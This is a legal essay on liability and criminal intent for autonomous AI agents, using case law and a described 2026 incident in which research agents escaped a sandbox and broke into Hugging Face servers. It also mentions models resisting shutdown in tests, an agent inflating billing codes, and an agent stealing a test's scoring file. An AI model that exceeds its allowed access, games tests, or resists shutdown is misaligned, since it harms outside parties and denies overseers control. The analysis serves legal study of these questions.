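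It is also unclear who should count as the employer. Making employers pay seems fair partly because they profit from the work, choose and supervise their staff, and can buy insurance. A company that deploys ten thousand AI agents is in much the same position, but the woman who wanted to book a class is not. If she counted as the employer, she would be liable for a design she could neither inspect nor change, while the company that sold her the assistant might escape liability.

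*Mobley v. Workday* shows another way a plaintiff might hold the seller liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023, he sued Workday but not the employers. The main federal statute on employment discrimination covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that Workday was an agent because the employers had delegated part of their hiring to it.

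In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on the software's unequal effects. The following May, she allowed Mobley's age discrimination claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law continue, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. These rulings allow Mobley to pursue his claims, but he has not yet proved them.

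Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, makes clear that the alleged agent is Workday itself, an ordinary company that can own property and appear in court. Commentators sometimes say instead that the court treated Workday's software as the agent. The software matters because it shows Workday's role. Lin described it as "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Chang would not extend this to a vendor that only supplied a database and left the scoring to the employer.

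Chang argues that a principal needs only a right to control its legal agent, even if it never uses that right. Workday's customers could object that they have no control over how its software ranks people, but they can cancel the contract, change the settings, audit the results or overrule a rejection. Similarly, a lawyer is a client's legal agent even though the client cannot dictate the lawyer's professional judgement.

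This argument is convincing for a hiring tool whose recommendations an employer can check. It would be less convincing for an AGI that worked unsupervised for months and hid some of what it did. The employer would still have the right to overrule the system, but couldn't use that right on actions it didn't know about.

*Mobley* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* differ mostly because of the statutes involved. Workday may have to answer for what its software did for its customers, while Perplexity probably does not. The CFAA is a criminal statute about whoever "accesses" a computer, and the Ninth Circuit read it cautiously. The discrimination statute is a civil one that names agents as possible defendants. The facts also differ, since Workday took over a job employers used to do themselves, whereas Perplexity's assistant, on the evidence before the court, carried out particular requests. A lawyer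 with a new case should therefore look at what the statute forbids and to whom it applies before arguing over whether AI is a tool or an agent.

### Making the system a legal person

A legislature could avoid these analogies by letting people sue the AI system itself, which wouldn't require giving the system every right a human has. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats legal personality as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately. For instance, without deciding whether an AI system is conscious, a legislature could let it make contracts so that it could be sanctioned for breaking them.

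The Law Commission lists some possible advantages of giving AI systems legal personality. It might fill the gaps where nobody else is liable, and it might encourage innovation by separating developers from the liabilities of their systems. It might also give AI systems an incentive to behave safely, if they could lose something by causing harm.

The Law Commission warns, however, that developers could use their systems as "liability shields", which would benefit developers but disadvantage everyone they might injure. Arranging for AI systems to hold money would also be complicated, and a judgment against a system without money would be worthless. If the tribunal in Moffatt's case had accepted that the chatbot was a separate entity, he would have been awarded 650 dollars against a chatbot with no bank account to pay it from.

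In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car had that status and killed someone, Chesterman argues, its manufacturer could tell the victim's family to sue the car. Supporters often compare AI systems to companies, but he finds the comparison weak because a company's decisions ultimately come from human beings. Courts already have to disregard the separate legal status of companies whose owners use them for fraud, and he expects AI persons to make such abuses worse.

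He concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but none has to and all should refrain for now. He would prefer to make AI systems' actions traceable, impose strict duties of oversight, and require those responsible to set aside money for potential harm. That seems right for today's systems, whose developers and operators are usually solvent companies. He accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, might force lawyers to reconsider. The Law Commission also doubts that any current system is advanced enough for legal personality, but it thinks the question is worth discussing now because the technology is developing quickly.

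The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects. California has addressed the defence that Air Canada tried. Under a statute that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to establish that the defendant was liable.

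Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, compare continuing to treat AI systems as objects with making suitably advanced ones "fictional" legal persons, like companies. Their proposal requires each system to be "individuated". A court has to know where one system ends and the next begins before it can treat an AI system as a person.

### How many actors there were

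Human beings have separate bodies, so courts rarely have to count them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant improve its slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and recruits other companies' AI agents to help. Three months later the FBI calls because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection. It is unclear who was responsible, or even how many AI actors took part.

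Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI system's act to a human or company, similar to the requirement that banks know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts the AI systems themselves into separate actors, each with reasonably stable and coherent goals. Courts need thin identification under any theory of liability, but they need thick identification only if they want to penalise AI systems directly.

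Arbel and colleagues think people will want the law to punish AI agents directly. Suppose a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Walmart. The company might have chosen and supervised its staff with care, while the employee, the one person who could easily have prevented the killings, would face no penalty. Similarly, a careful user may have no idea what an AI agent is about to do. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, so they would adapt to legal penalties too, whether or not they are conscious.

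This is plausible, but it depends on penalties reaching whatever has the goal. Imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame for everything. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each is equally happy whichever of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on. In that case, the law has to punish both as if they were one person.

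Developers can copy an AI agent in moments, so this problem could arise constantly. Suppose that 1,200 copies of one model break a rule that carries a penalty of $10,000 per violator. The total penalty depends on who counts as a violator, even though the conduct and the harm stay the same. If the model is the violator, the total is $10,000. If each running copy is a violator, the total is $12 million. If the copies had formed forty teams, each with its own goal, and a court counted teams, the total would be $400,000.

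Each method of counting creates different incentives. If the law counts models, the first copy to break the rule incurs a $10,000 penalty and the other 1,199 add nothing. If it counts copies, an operator can reduce the penalty to $10,000 by giving all the work to one copy and waiting longer. Arbel and colleagues argue that counting by goals would deter the right actors, but a court would need to know what the goals were. Agents in a swarm may share a goal without sharing a model, or the reverse. Developers can also update an agent piece by piece until little of the original remains.

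It isn't clear what an AI agent would regard as a loss to itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which several models resisted being switched off. They resisted more when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models may care about their copies. This evidence is weak, because a model that learned from human writing might react to a dramatic warning without any settled view of what counts as itself.

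Their solution is to create legal boundaries instead of looking for natural ones. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or "A-corp", which AI systems would run but humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners' names would be public. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other AI systems.

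The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AI systems needed for their goals. Paying damages would leave them with less of both. The manager would therefore have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and to monitor them. Badly run A-corps would eventually lose their resources and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single actors with coherent goals, so that courts would not need to settle what an AI system is.

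A-corps would make the sum above easy to calculate. If all 1,200 copies worked for one A-corp, there would be one violator and a $10,000 penalty. If they worked for three, the penalties would total $30,000. But lawmakers would still have to make the penalty large enough to matter. They would also have to stop owners from running risky projects through A-corps with almost no assets, which is a new form of Chesterman's objection. Laws like Idaho's might not rule out A-corps, since the legal person would be the corporation and not the AI, but ordinary company law might. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

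The certificate is the proposal's weakest point. It suits acts that depend on legal recognition, such as buying computing power or signing a lease. An AI agent that breaks into a server has no reason to present one. The July agents used other people's credentials, so Hugging Face could not have learned who was attacking it from a register of A-corps. Investigators would still have had to trace the agents back to OpenAI.

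## Whose state of mind counts

Investigators found that the July attackers were OpenAI's agents. But to convict a person of hacking, a prosecutor also has to prove what that person intended or knew, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI was thinking about Hugging Face's servers.

An article on Mondaq gives a simpler example. A hospital in financial trouble has an AI agent assign billing codes and invoice the US government, with instructions to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent works out that the hospital needs more income to survive, and starts choosing codes that inflate the bills. A human clerk who did this would commit health care fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. But the offence requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital knew the bills were inflated. The managers may have been careless not to check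 the invoices, but carelessness doesn't meet that requirement.

Criminal law has a rule for crimes that one person commits through another. If a man tricks a nurse into injecting a patient with a fatal dose of poison that she believes is medicine, the nurse is an "innocent agent" and he is guilty of murder. The rule requires a guilty mind behind the innocent agent. That condition is missing in the hospital fraud, where the software did whatever planning the fraud involved and the people behind it were innocent.

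Prosecutors usually can't fill this gap by making the employer answer for the agent, as a claimant might in tort. The Mondaq article explains that the US Constitution generally forbids criminal punishment without some personal fault. American courts do hold companies responsible for their employees' crimes, but they still look for an employee who had the wrongful intent. Intent is therefore harder to deal with than attribution, because a court can decide by rule that a program's purchase counts as its user's, whereas a state of mind is supposed to be a fact about somebody.

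### Judging people by what they should have done

One answer is to stop looking for intent. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that today's AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do, and propose holding the people who design, deploy and use these systems to objective standards, which depend on how a reasonable person would have behaved. A court could require those people to take reasonable care, make them strictly liable, or presume that they intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

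Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Language models often make up false statements about real people, but nobody can show that a model did so with malice. If a model falsely called a senator a thief, the company behind it might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin argue that the malice rule exists to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing people, and a program cannot be afraid. They would treat the false statement like a defect in a product and ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, such as filtering the model's output.

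This is a sensible way to decide who should pay compensation. But even if a model can't fear liability, the company behind it can, and might stop it from discussing politicians at all.

In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars a judge in a criminal case from telling the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The prosecution has to prove intent. Jurors may infer it from what was foreseeable, but they cannot be required to.

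Objective standards also don't help much when intention is what makes an act wrong. "Spoofing" a financial market means placing an order you intend to cancel, to mislead other traders about demand. Traders cancel honest orders all the time, so the same order can be lawful or criminal depending on the plan behind it. The Mondaq article imagines a trading firm whose AI agent learned from a version of the US Code that predates the 2010 ban on spoofing, and so concluded that spoofing was legal. Before a court can ask whether the firm took reasonable care to prevent spoofing, it has to know whether the agent was spoofing, which depends on what the orders were for.

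### Reading intent from behaviour

Gervais and Nay would let a court treat a system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. They propose five factors:

- **Autonomy:** whether the system chose its own methods under a broad instruction.
- **Persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing the same objective.
- **Reliance:** whether its designers made it seem trustworthy or caring, so that people would depend on it.
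- **Opacity:** whether even its designers cannot reconstruct why it acted as it did.
- **Setting:** whether it worked in a high-risk field such as health care, or with vulnerable people such as children.

In the July 2026 intrusion, autonomy and persistence point strongly towards intention, because no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face and they worked at it for days. Reliance is irrelevant because Hugging Face never trusted them. The evidence on opacity is mixed, since the agents left detailed notes but OpenAI deactivated the main model before outside investigators could question it. The setting was risky because OpenAI was testing hacking skills with the usual filters switched off. Gervais and Nay do not say how much weight each factor should have, so two judges could agree about all five and still reach different results.

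A bigger problem with the list is that it includes opacity. Autonomy and persistence are evidence of purpose, as they would be in a human, but a system is hardly more likely to have done something on purpose because nobody can work out why it did it. Gervais and Nay include opacity because victims would otherwise lose whenever a developer could not explain its own product, and they suggest that courts could draw inferences against such a developer. That may be fair in a civil case, but in a criminal case it would turn a gap in the prosecution's evidence into a point against the defendant. Gervais and Nay accept that conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

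In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also start from the system's behaviour, but use it as evidence of human fault. They treat how strongly the system pursues goals as a stand-in for intent, how well it predicts consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for its makers' care. They then draw a graph of everyone and everything involved, including other AI systems, to trace which human choices led to the harm.

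Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user asked only for a report, did not know about the copying and could not have supervised it, while the developer can point to its product's many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang want to prevent the system's independence from obscuring the choices people made in building and deploying it.

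The July intrusion gives them plenty of evidence. OpenAI trained its research model for persistence and teamwork, and the agents were persistent and worked as a team. OpenAI also did not run its monitoring software on the tests. But a system's behaviour is better evidence of how people trained it than of what they wanted. If you give your dog a biscuit whenever it brings something home, and it starts stealing the neighbours' shoes, the thefts show that you trained it badly, not that you wanted the shoes. OpenAI learned only after the intrusion what its training had been rewarding. Mukherjee and Chang's method could help prove carelessness, and perhaps recklessness if someone had noticed the problem earlier, but it is a weak way to prove that a human intended a break-in.

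### A definition of intent that a court could calculate

Some computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to test for it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that you intend an outcome if it is part of your reason for acting. They test for this by supposing that you would have got the outcome anyway. If some other action would then have been at least as good for you, you intended the outcome.

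Suppose an AI agent is taking a test like the one in July. If it keeps working honestly, it has a 20% chance of passing. It could instead break into another company's server and copy a file that explains how the test is scored, which would raise its chance to 80%. A pass is worth 100 points to the agent. The break-in would use computing power worth 10 points. It would also be certain to crash the server, which would cost the agent another 5 points because the server is useful to it. The expected values are:

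- Break in: 0.8 × 100 − 10 − 5 = 65
- Work honestly: 0.2 × 100 = 20

The agent breaks in. We can test whether it intended a particular outcome by supposing it would get that outcome without breaking in, then recalculating the value of working honestly. If the new value is at least 65, the agent no longer has a reason to break in, so it intended the outcome.

| What the agent gets anyway | Value of working honestly | Did it intend this? |
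|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of passing | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | Yes, as an end |
| The scoring file | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | Yes, as a means |
| A login to the server, and so the file | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | Yes, as a means |
| The crash | 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 | No, it was a side effect |

The full definition also covers combinations of outcomes, but counts only the smallest combination that would change the agent's choice. Without that condition, the crash would count as intended whenever it was combined with the file, because an agent that got both whatever it did would score 75 and stay honest. But the file alone would have been enough to keep it honest.

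This agent intended to enter the server but not to damage it, a distinction that matters a great deal in hacking cases. But it knew the crash was coming, so under the *Model Penal Code* it would have caused the crash knowingly. If a defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain, an English jury may even find that the defendant intended it. Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* therefore defines these kinds of intent separately. Ashton points out that developers need such definitions too, because they cannot forbid an algorithm to spoof a market unless they can specify the intention they are forbidding.

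The obvious weakness of this definition is that a language model does not contain a list of numbers for what everything is worth to it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) uses a related definition but infers a system's intentions from its behavior. This approach suits AI agents better than people, because researchers can restart a copy of an agent from the moment of decision. They could give a hundred copies the scoring file and count how many still attacked.

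The answer also depends on which alternative the court considers. If the agent could have broken in more carefully and still copied the file, the file does not explain why the agent chose the careless method. A court could deal with this by always comparing the act with a lawful alternative. Even then, the court would learn only the system's aim. In the spoofing case, that would settle whether spoofing took place, but the prosecutor would still need a human or a company to charge.

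### The hacking statute

The CFAA contains several offences that might fit the July 2026 intrusion. They require different states of mind.

| Offence | State of mind the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | The defendant intentionally gained unauthorised access |
| Computer fraud, (a)(4) | The defendant knowingly gained unauthorised access and intended to defraud |
| Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | The defendant knowingly sent the code and intended damage |
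| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | The defendant intentionally gained unauthorised access and was reckless about damage |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | The defendant intentionally gained unauthorised access, whatever they thought about damage |

The engineer who started the tests on 7 July meant the agents to attack software inside a sandbox that belonged to OpenAI, which was lawful. She did not mean them to enter Hugging Face's servers and did not know that they had. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Justice Department policy directs prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. If the engineer had seen the attack on her screen on 11 July and let it run out of curiosity, prosecutors might be able to prove that she knew. But OpenAI found no evidence of its involvement until a week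 after the attack had ended.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company in OpenAI's position could face liability for reckless damage. OpenAI switched off the safeguards on a very capable hacking model and left it a link to the outside world. That may well have been reckless, but under (a)(5)(B) recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that somebody intended the access. The paper also cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a remote software update allegedly damaged a customer's car. Porsche intended to send the update to the car, though not to cause damage.

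*United States v. Morris* (1991) has the same limitation. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. He wanted it to spread without attracting attention, so he designed it to skip most machines that already had a copy. He badly underestimated how often it would return to the same machines, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. At trial, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The federal appeals court in New York held that, under the statute as it then stood, the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

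Morris did not pick the individual computers or watch his program enter them. His conviction therefore shows that people can be convicted even when their software acts by itself. But he wrote the program to get into other people's computers. The modern equivalent would be someone who tells an AI agent to break into a competitor's network and is surprised by how much it destroys. OpenAI's engineers, by contrast, never wanted a break-in outside the sandbox.

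In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird considers less clear-cut cases. If a user gives vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, the firm expects courts to ask whether a break-in was so foreseeable that the user knowingly took part in it. If neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated the break-in, criminal intent would be much harder to prove. The firm adds that this could change if the operator had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls. OpenAI did both to some extent, though it had an ordinary reason for disabling its filters.

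### Wilful blindness and repeated accidents

Courts treat people as knowing facts they deliberately avoid learning. The leading modern case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent dispute. A company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind, and so counts as knowing a fact, if they believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness or negligence is not enough.

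OpenAI left its monitoring software off during the tests, which is the obvious place to look for wilful blindness. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This would be wilful blindness only if somebody believed that the agents were probably breaking into other companies and left the monitor off to avoid finding out. The doctrine doesn't apply if they left it off to save money or because nobody got round to turning it on. Even a successful argument would establish only knowledge, whereas most of the offences above require an intention to gain access.

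Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. After several such incidents, Kajunju would treat a further incident as at least "knowing".

Whether that is right depends on what the company has to know. Anthropic's first review found that Claude had attacked real organisations in about six of 141,006 test runs, or one in 23,500. At that rate, an engineer who starts a single run can be almost certain that it will not lead to an attack. A company that plans another 141,006 runs under the same conditions has a better than 99% chance of at least one attack. That makes an attack practically certain, which is enough for knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*.

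Courts would probably be reluctant to go that far. A company that builds long tunnels may be practically certain that some workers will die, but nobody says it knowingly kills them. Lawyers ask whether it took enough precautions. A developer that carried on without fixing a known fault would be in a worse position, because it would be consciously taking an unjustified risk. That would be reckless, but the CFAA has no offence of recklessly letting software break into somebody else's computer. Reckless endangerment is a crime under other laws, but the *Model Penal Code* version requires a danger of death or serious injury, which the theft of private code does not create.

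### Ohm's evidence to the Senate

The agents come closest to having the state of mind the CFAA requires, because some of them wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on anyway. On 30 September 2026 Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee to take any of the long reports on the incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". According to Johnson, Ohm said the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

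This shows how little is missing from the case, but a court can't make that substitution. An AI agent is not a person who can be charged, and no court has yet treated its notes as the thoughts of the company that runs it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's warning that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws. According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), Ohm told the senators that companies might already be liable under negligence law, product liability rules, and statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices. He also urged them to consider strict liability for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That would probably not have covered the July 2026 intrusion, unless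 Congress counted Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

Prosecutors don't seem eager to test the point. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), reports that the FBI director wants to pursue people who create models to commit crimes, which would leave out OpenAI. The day after the hearing, two senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would expose developers and operators to civil and criminal liability for such hacks, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

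On 29 September a non-profit legal group sued OpenAI under California's hacking statute, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone or something to access them. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The wording about causing access helps the group, since OpenAI's tests plainly did cause it. But the group still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, even though California no longer lets defendants argue that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

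In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI on different claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). NPR reports that, according to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are unproven, but they are easier to prove than an intention to hack anyone because they concern what OpenAI's staff knew and decided.

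### Adding up what employees knew

Even if no individual at OpenAI knew enough to be guilty, a court might combine what its employees knew and attribute all of it to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and a second employee knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that a company should not escape liability because it divides knowledge among employees along with their work. The prosecution also had to prove that the bank broke the rules wilfully, and the court found wilfulness in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

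Other judges dislike this idea, which lawyers call collective knowledge. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply it to Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor accused of making false claims for government money. The court objected that, under this idea, the company could face triple damages even if no single employee knew a claim was false.

Different people at OpenAI held different pieces of information. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. The on-call staff dealt with the June alarm, and the leaders who handled the July outage missed the significance of the message board. If their knowledge is combined, the company knew its agents could escape, coordinate and seize control of computers, and it restarted the tests anyway.

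This would be good evidence that the company was reckless, but it would not show that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's servers. Combining what different people knew can show that the company knew more than any one of them did, but it cannot create an intention that none of them had.

Nobody knew what the agents' notes said, although OpenAI's computers stored them throughout the attack. When a human legal agent learns something important to their job, the law usually treats the principal as knowing it too, which lawyers call imputation. A program is not a legal agent, so the rule does not apply to it directly. If judges extended the rule to AI agents by analogy, OpenAI would have "known" by 11 July that its agents were inside Hugging Face without permission, since the agents knew it in the relevant sense. This would help prosecutors, but it would also mean that every operator was deemed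 to know whatever its systems had written, including millions of words that no human could read in time. That would amount to strict liability labelled as knowledge, and lawmakers who want strict liability should say so openly.

### The programmer's knowledge

A civil court in Singapore has already had to decide what a trading program's owner knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies automatically on an exchange that Quoine ran. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had written its trading program and set it to offer ether at ten bitcoin each if it lacked enough price information, although the market price was about 0.04. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's usual supply of prices and orders, and the exchange's software began to sell some customers' holdings automatically. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin, instead of about 12 at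 a normal price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and B2C2 could not enforce them. Under Singapore contract law, much depended on whether B2C2 had known about the mistake. But two computer programs had made the trades with no human watching, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

Because these programs were deterministic, always responding to the same inputs in the same way, the Court of Appeal looked to the programmer for what B2C2 "knew". The majority considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had expected such an offer to succeed only if the other side was mistaken, and had meant to take advantage of that mistake. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if its information failed, so B2C2 won on this point. Jonathan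 Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on seeing the trades, and that any such trader would have spotted the error immediately.

Boonen had typed the number ten himself, but an AI agent that wrote its own trading strategy might discover that it could charge absurd prices whenever an exchange broke down, without any human choosing those prices or knowing about them. If a court looked only at what the developer knew when building the system, the developer would benefit from knowing less. An operator could make a fortune from a strategy that would be dishonest if a human had adopted it, and could truthfully deny having thought of it.

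The majority's reasoning would still be useful because it extends beyond the moment of programming, so a court could ask what the operator learned while the system was running. That could matter a great deal with an AGI that worked for months, because its operator would have many chances to notice odd profits. Mance's test would also be useful because it doesn't need a programmer. A judge can ask what an honest trader would have made of the trades, whether a human, a simple program or an AGI proposed them. But the test suits contract law, where the remedy is to cancel a bargain, better than criminal law, where it would punish people for what they failed to notice.

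### What jurors might think

American juries often decide whether a defendant had the required state of mind, so it matters whether ordinary people think machines can have guilty minds. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, had 513 people read about a human, a group or a robot that knowingly took a serious risk of harming others. The participants blamed all three to a similar degree, and were about as willing to call the robot reckless as the human or the group. Most did not choose the option of saying that the robot "knew" the risk only in a figurative sense. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suspect that this was because participants were reluctant to excuse the humans responsible.

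Their related experiment, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), gave 347 participants a story about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. Participants were more likely to call the system reckless if it seemed more sophisticated, and they then shifted more of the blame from its human user to the system. This supports the earlier result, though it comes from the same researchers and uses much the same method. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima and colleagues (2021) also found that people wanted to punish AI systems that caused harm. But their participants did not think the systems had mental states, so the two teams disagree about why people blame machines.

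The shift in blame could help a developer on trial. California can forbid OpenAI's lawyers to argue that the agents acted autonomously, but the jurors will hear how the agents planned the attack and encouraged one another, and may draw that conclusion themselves. These experiments used short written stories and took place before most people had talked to a chatbot. Jurors who now give AI agents orders at work every day might be quicker to blame either the machine or whoever was supposed to be watching it.

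## When a plan becomes a legal wrong

A burglar who only sketches a route to the safe has usually committed no crime. But the police can arrest him before he steals anything, either for attempted burglary once he has gone far enough towards carrying out the plan, or for conspiracy once he has agreed on it with somebody else. Lawmakers wrote these rules for people, who rarely write out a detailed plan for a crime unless they are seriously considering it. An AI agent can write a forty-step plan in a minute, so machine-made plans will be far more common, and each may be weaker evidence of intent.

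### Attempt

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person attempts a crime by purposely taking a "substantial step" towards it. The step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. Steps that can qualify include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the scene of a planned crime and possessing tools made specially for it. Older American tests mostly measured how close the defendant had come to finishing. According to the treatise chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the Code's test depends instead on what the defendant has already done. In *People v. Lehnert* (2007), the Colorado Supreme Court used this approach to restore the attempted murder conviction of a woman who had collected parts for a pipe bomb but not finished building it.

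English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which usually comes later than the act the Code requires. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man just outside a post office with an imitation gun and a threatening note. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in. A court applying the Code could well have upheld the conviction.

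Suppose a bus company wants to win a city's school transport contract, and somebody writes a plan with forty steps. Thirty-eight are unobjectionable, such as reading the city's past decisions and working out fuel costs. The other two are to trick a rival's employee into typing a password into a fake login page, and then to use the password to read the rival's bid. If Ruth, the company's bid manager, wrote the plan and carried it out herself, her position would change roughly like this:

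| Day | What Ruth does | Under the Code | In England |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the plan and saves it | No attempt | No attempt |
| 5 | Lists the rival's bid staff from public sources | Probably no attempt | No attempt |
| 12 | Registers a web address one letter different from the rival's and builds a copy of its login page | Probably an attempt | Probably no attempt yet |
| 20 | Emails the fake page to an employee | Attempt | Probably an attempt |
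| 21 | Logs in and reads the bid | Completed crime | Completed crime |

Even the fake login page could be lawful by itself, because security firms build such pages to train their clients' staff. Ruth might say she was planning a training day, but the document from day 1 would make this hard to believe. Writing the plan was not an attempt, but the plan can be used to prove that an otherwise ambiguous act eleven days later was one.

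England also has separate offences for some kinds of preparation. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess an article for use in fraud, and "article" includes electronic data. A prosecutor could argue that the saved plan was such an article, but would have to prove that Ruth intended somebody to use it for fraud.

Now suppose the company's AI agent writes the plan and carries it out, while Ruth believes it is still working on fuel costs. The same things happen on the same days, but nobody has attempted a crime. The agent cannot commit one, and Ruth had no criminal purpose. If she opens the file on day 2, reads the step about the password and clicks "approve", she adopts the plan. By day 12 she is in much the same position as if she had built the fake page herself. If she only skims the file and misses that step, she has been careless, which is not enough for an attempt.

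A machine's unexecuted plan is therefore weak evidence against the humans around it unless they read the plan. It is also weaker evidence of the machine's own aim than a human's plan is of theirs. Ruth would be unlikely to spend a week planning a detailed fraud that she had no thought of committing, but an AI agent might draft ten plans to compare them and reject nine. The agent's next actions are better evidence of its aim. If it bought the web address, it was probably following the plan. A plan that someone read can also matter in a negligence case, because it shows that the company had warning of what its agent might do.

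Timing is another problem. Attempt law lets the police step in after a person's purpose has become clear but before the harm occurs. Ruth left eight days between building the page and sending it. An AI agent could spend months on harmless steps, then build the page, send it and read the bid within minutes of the employee's reply. A substantial step that comes so late leaves little time to prevent the crime.

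### Conspiracy

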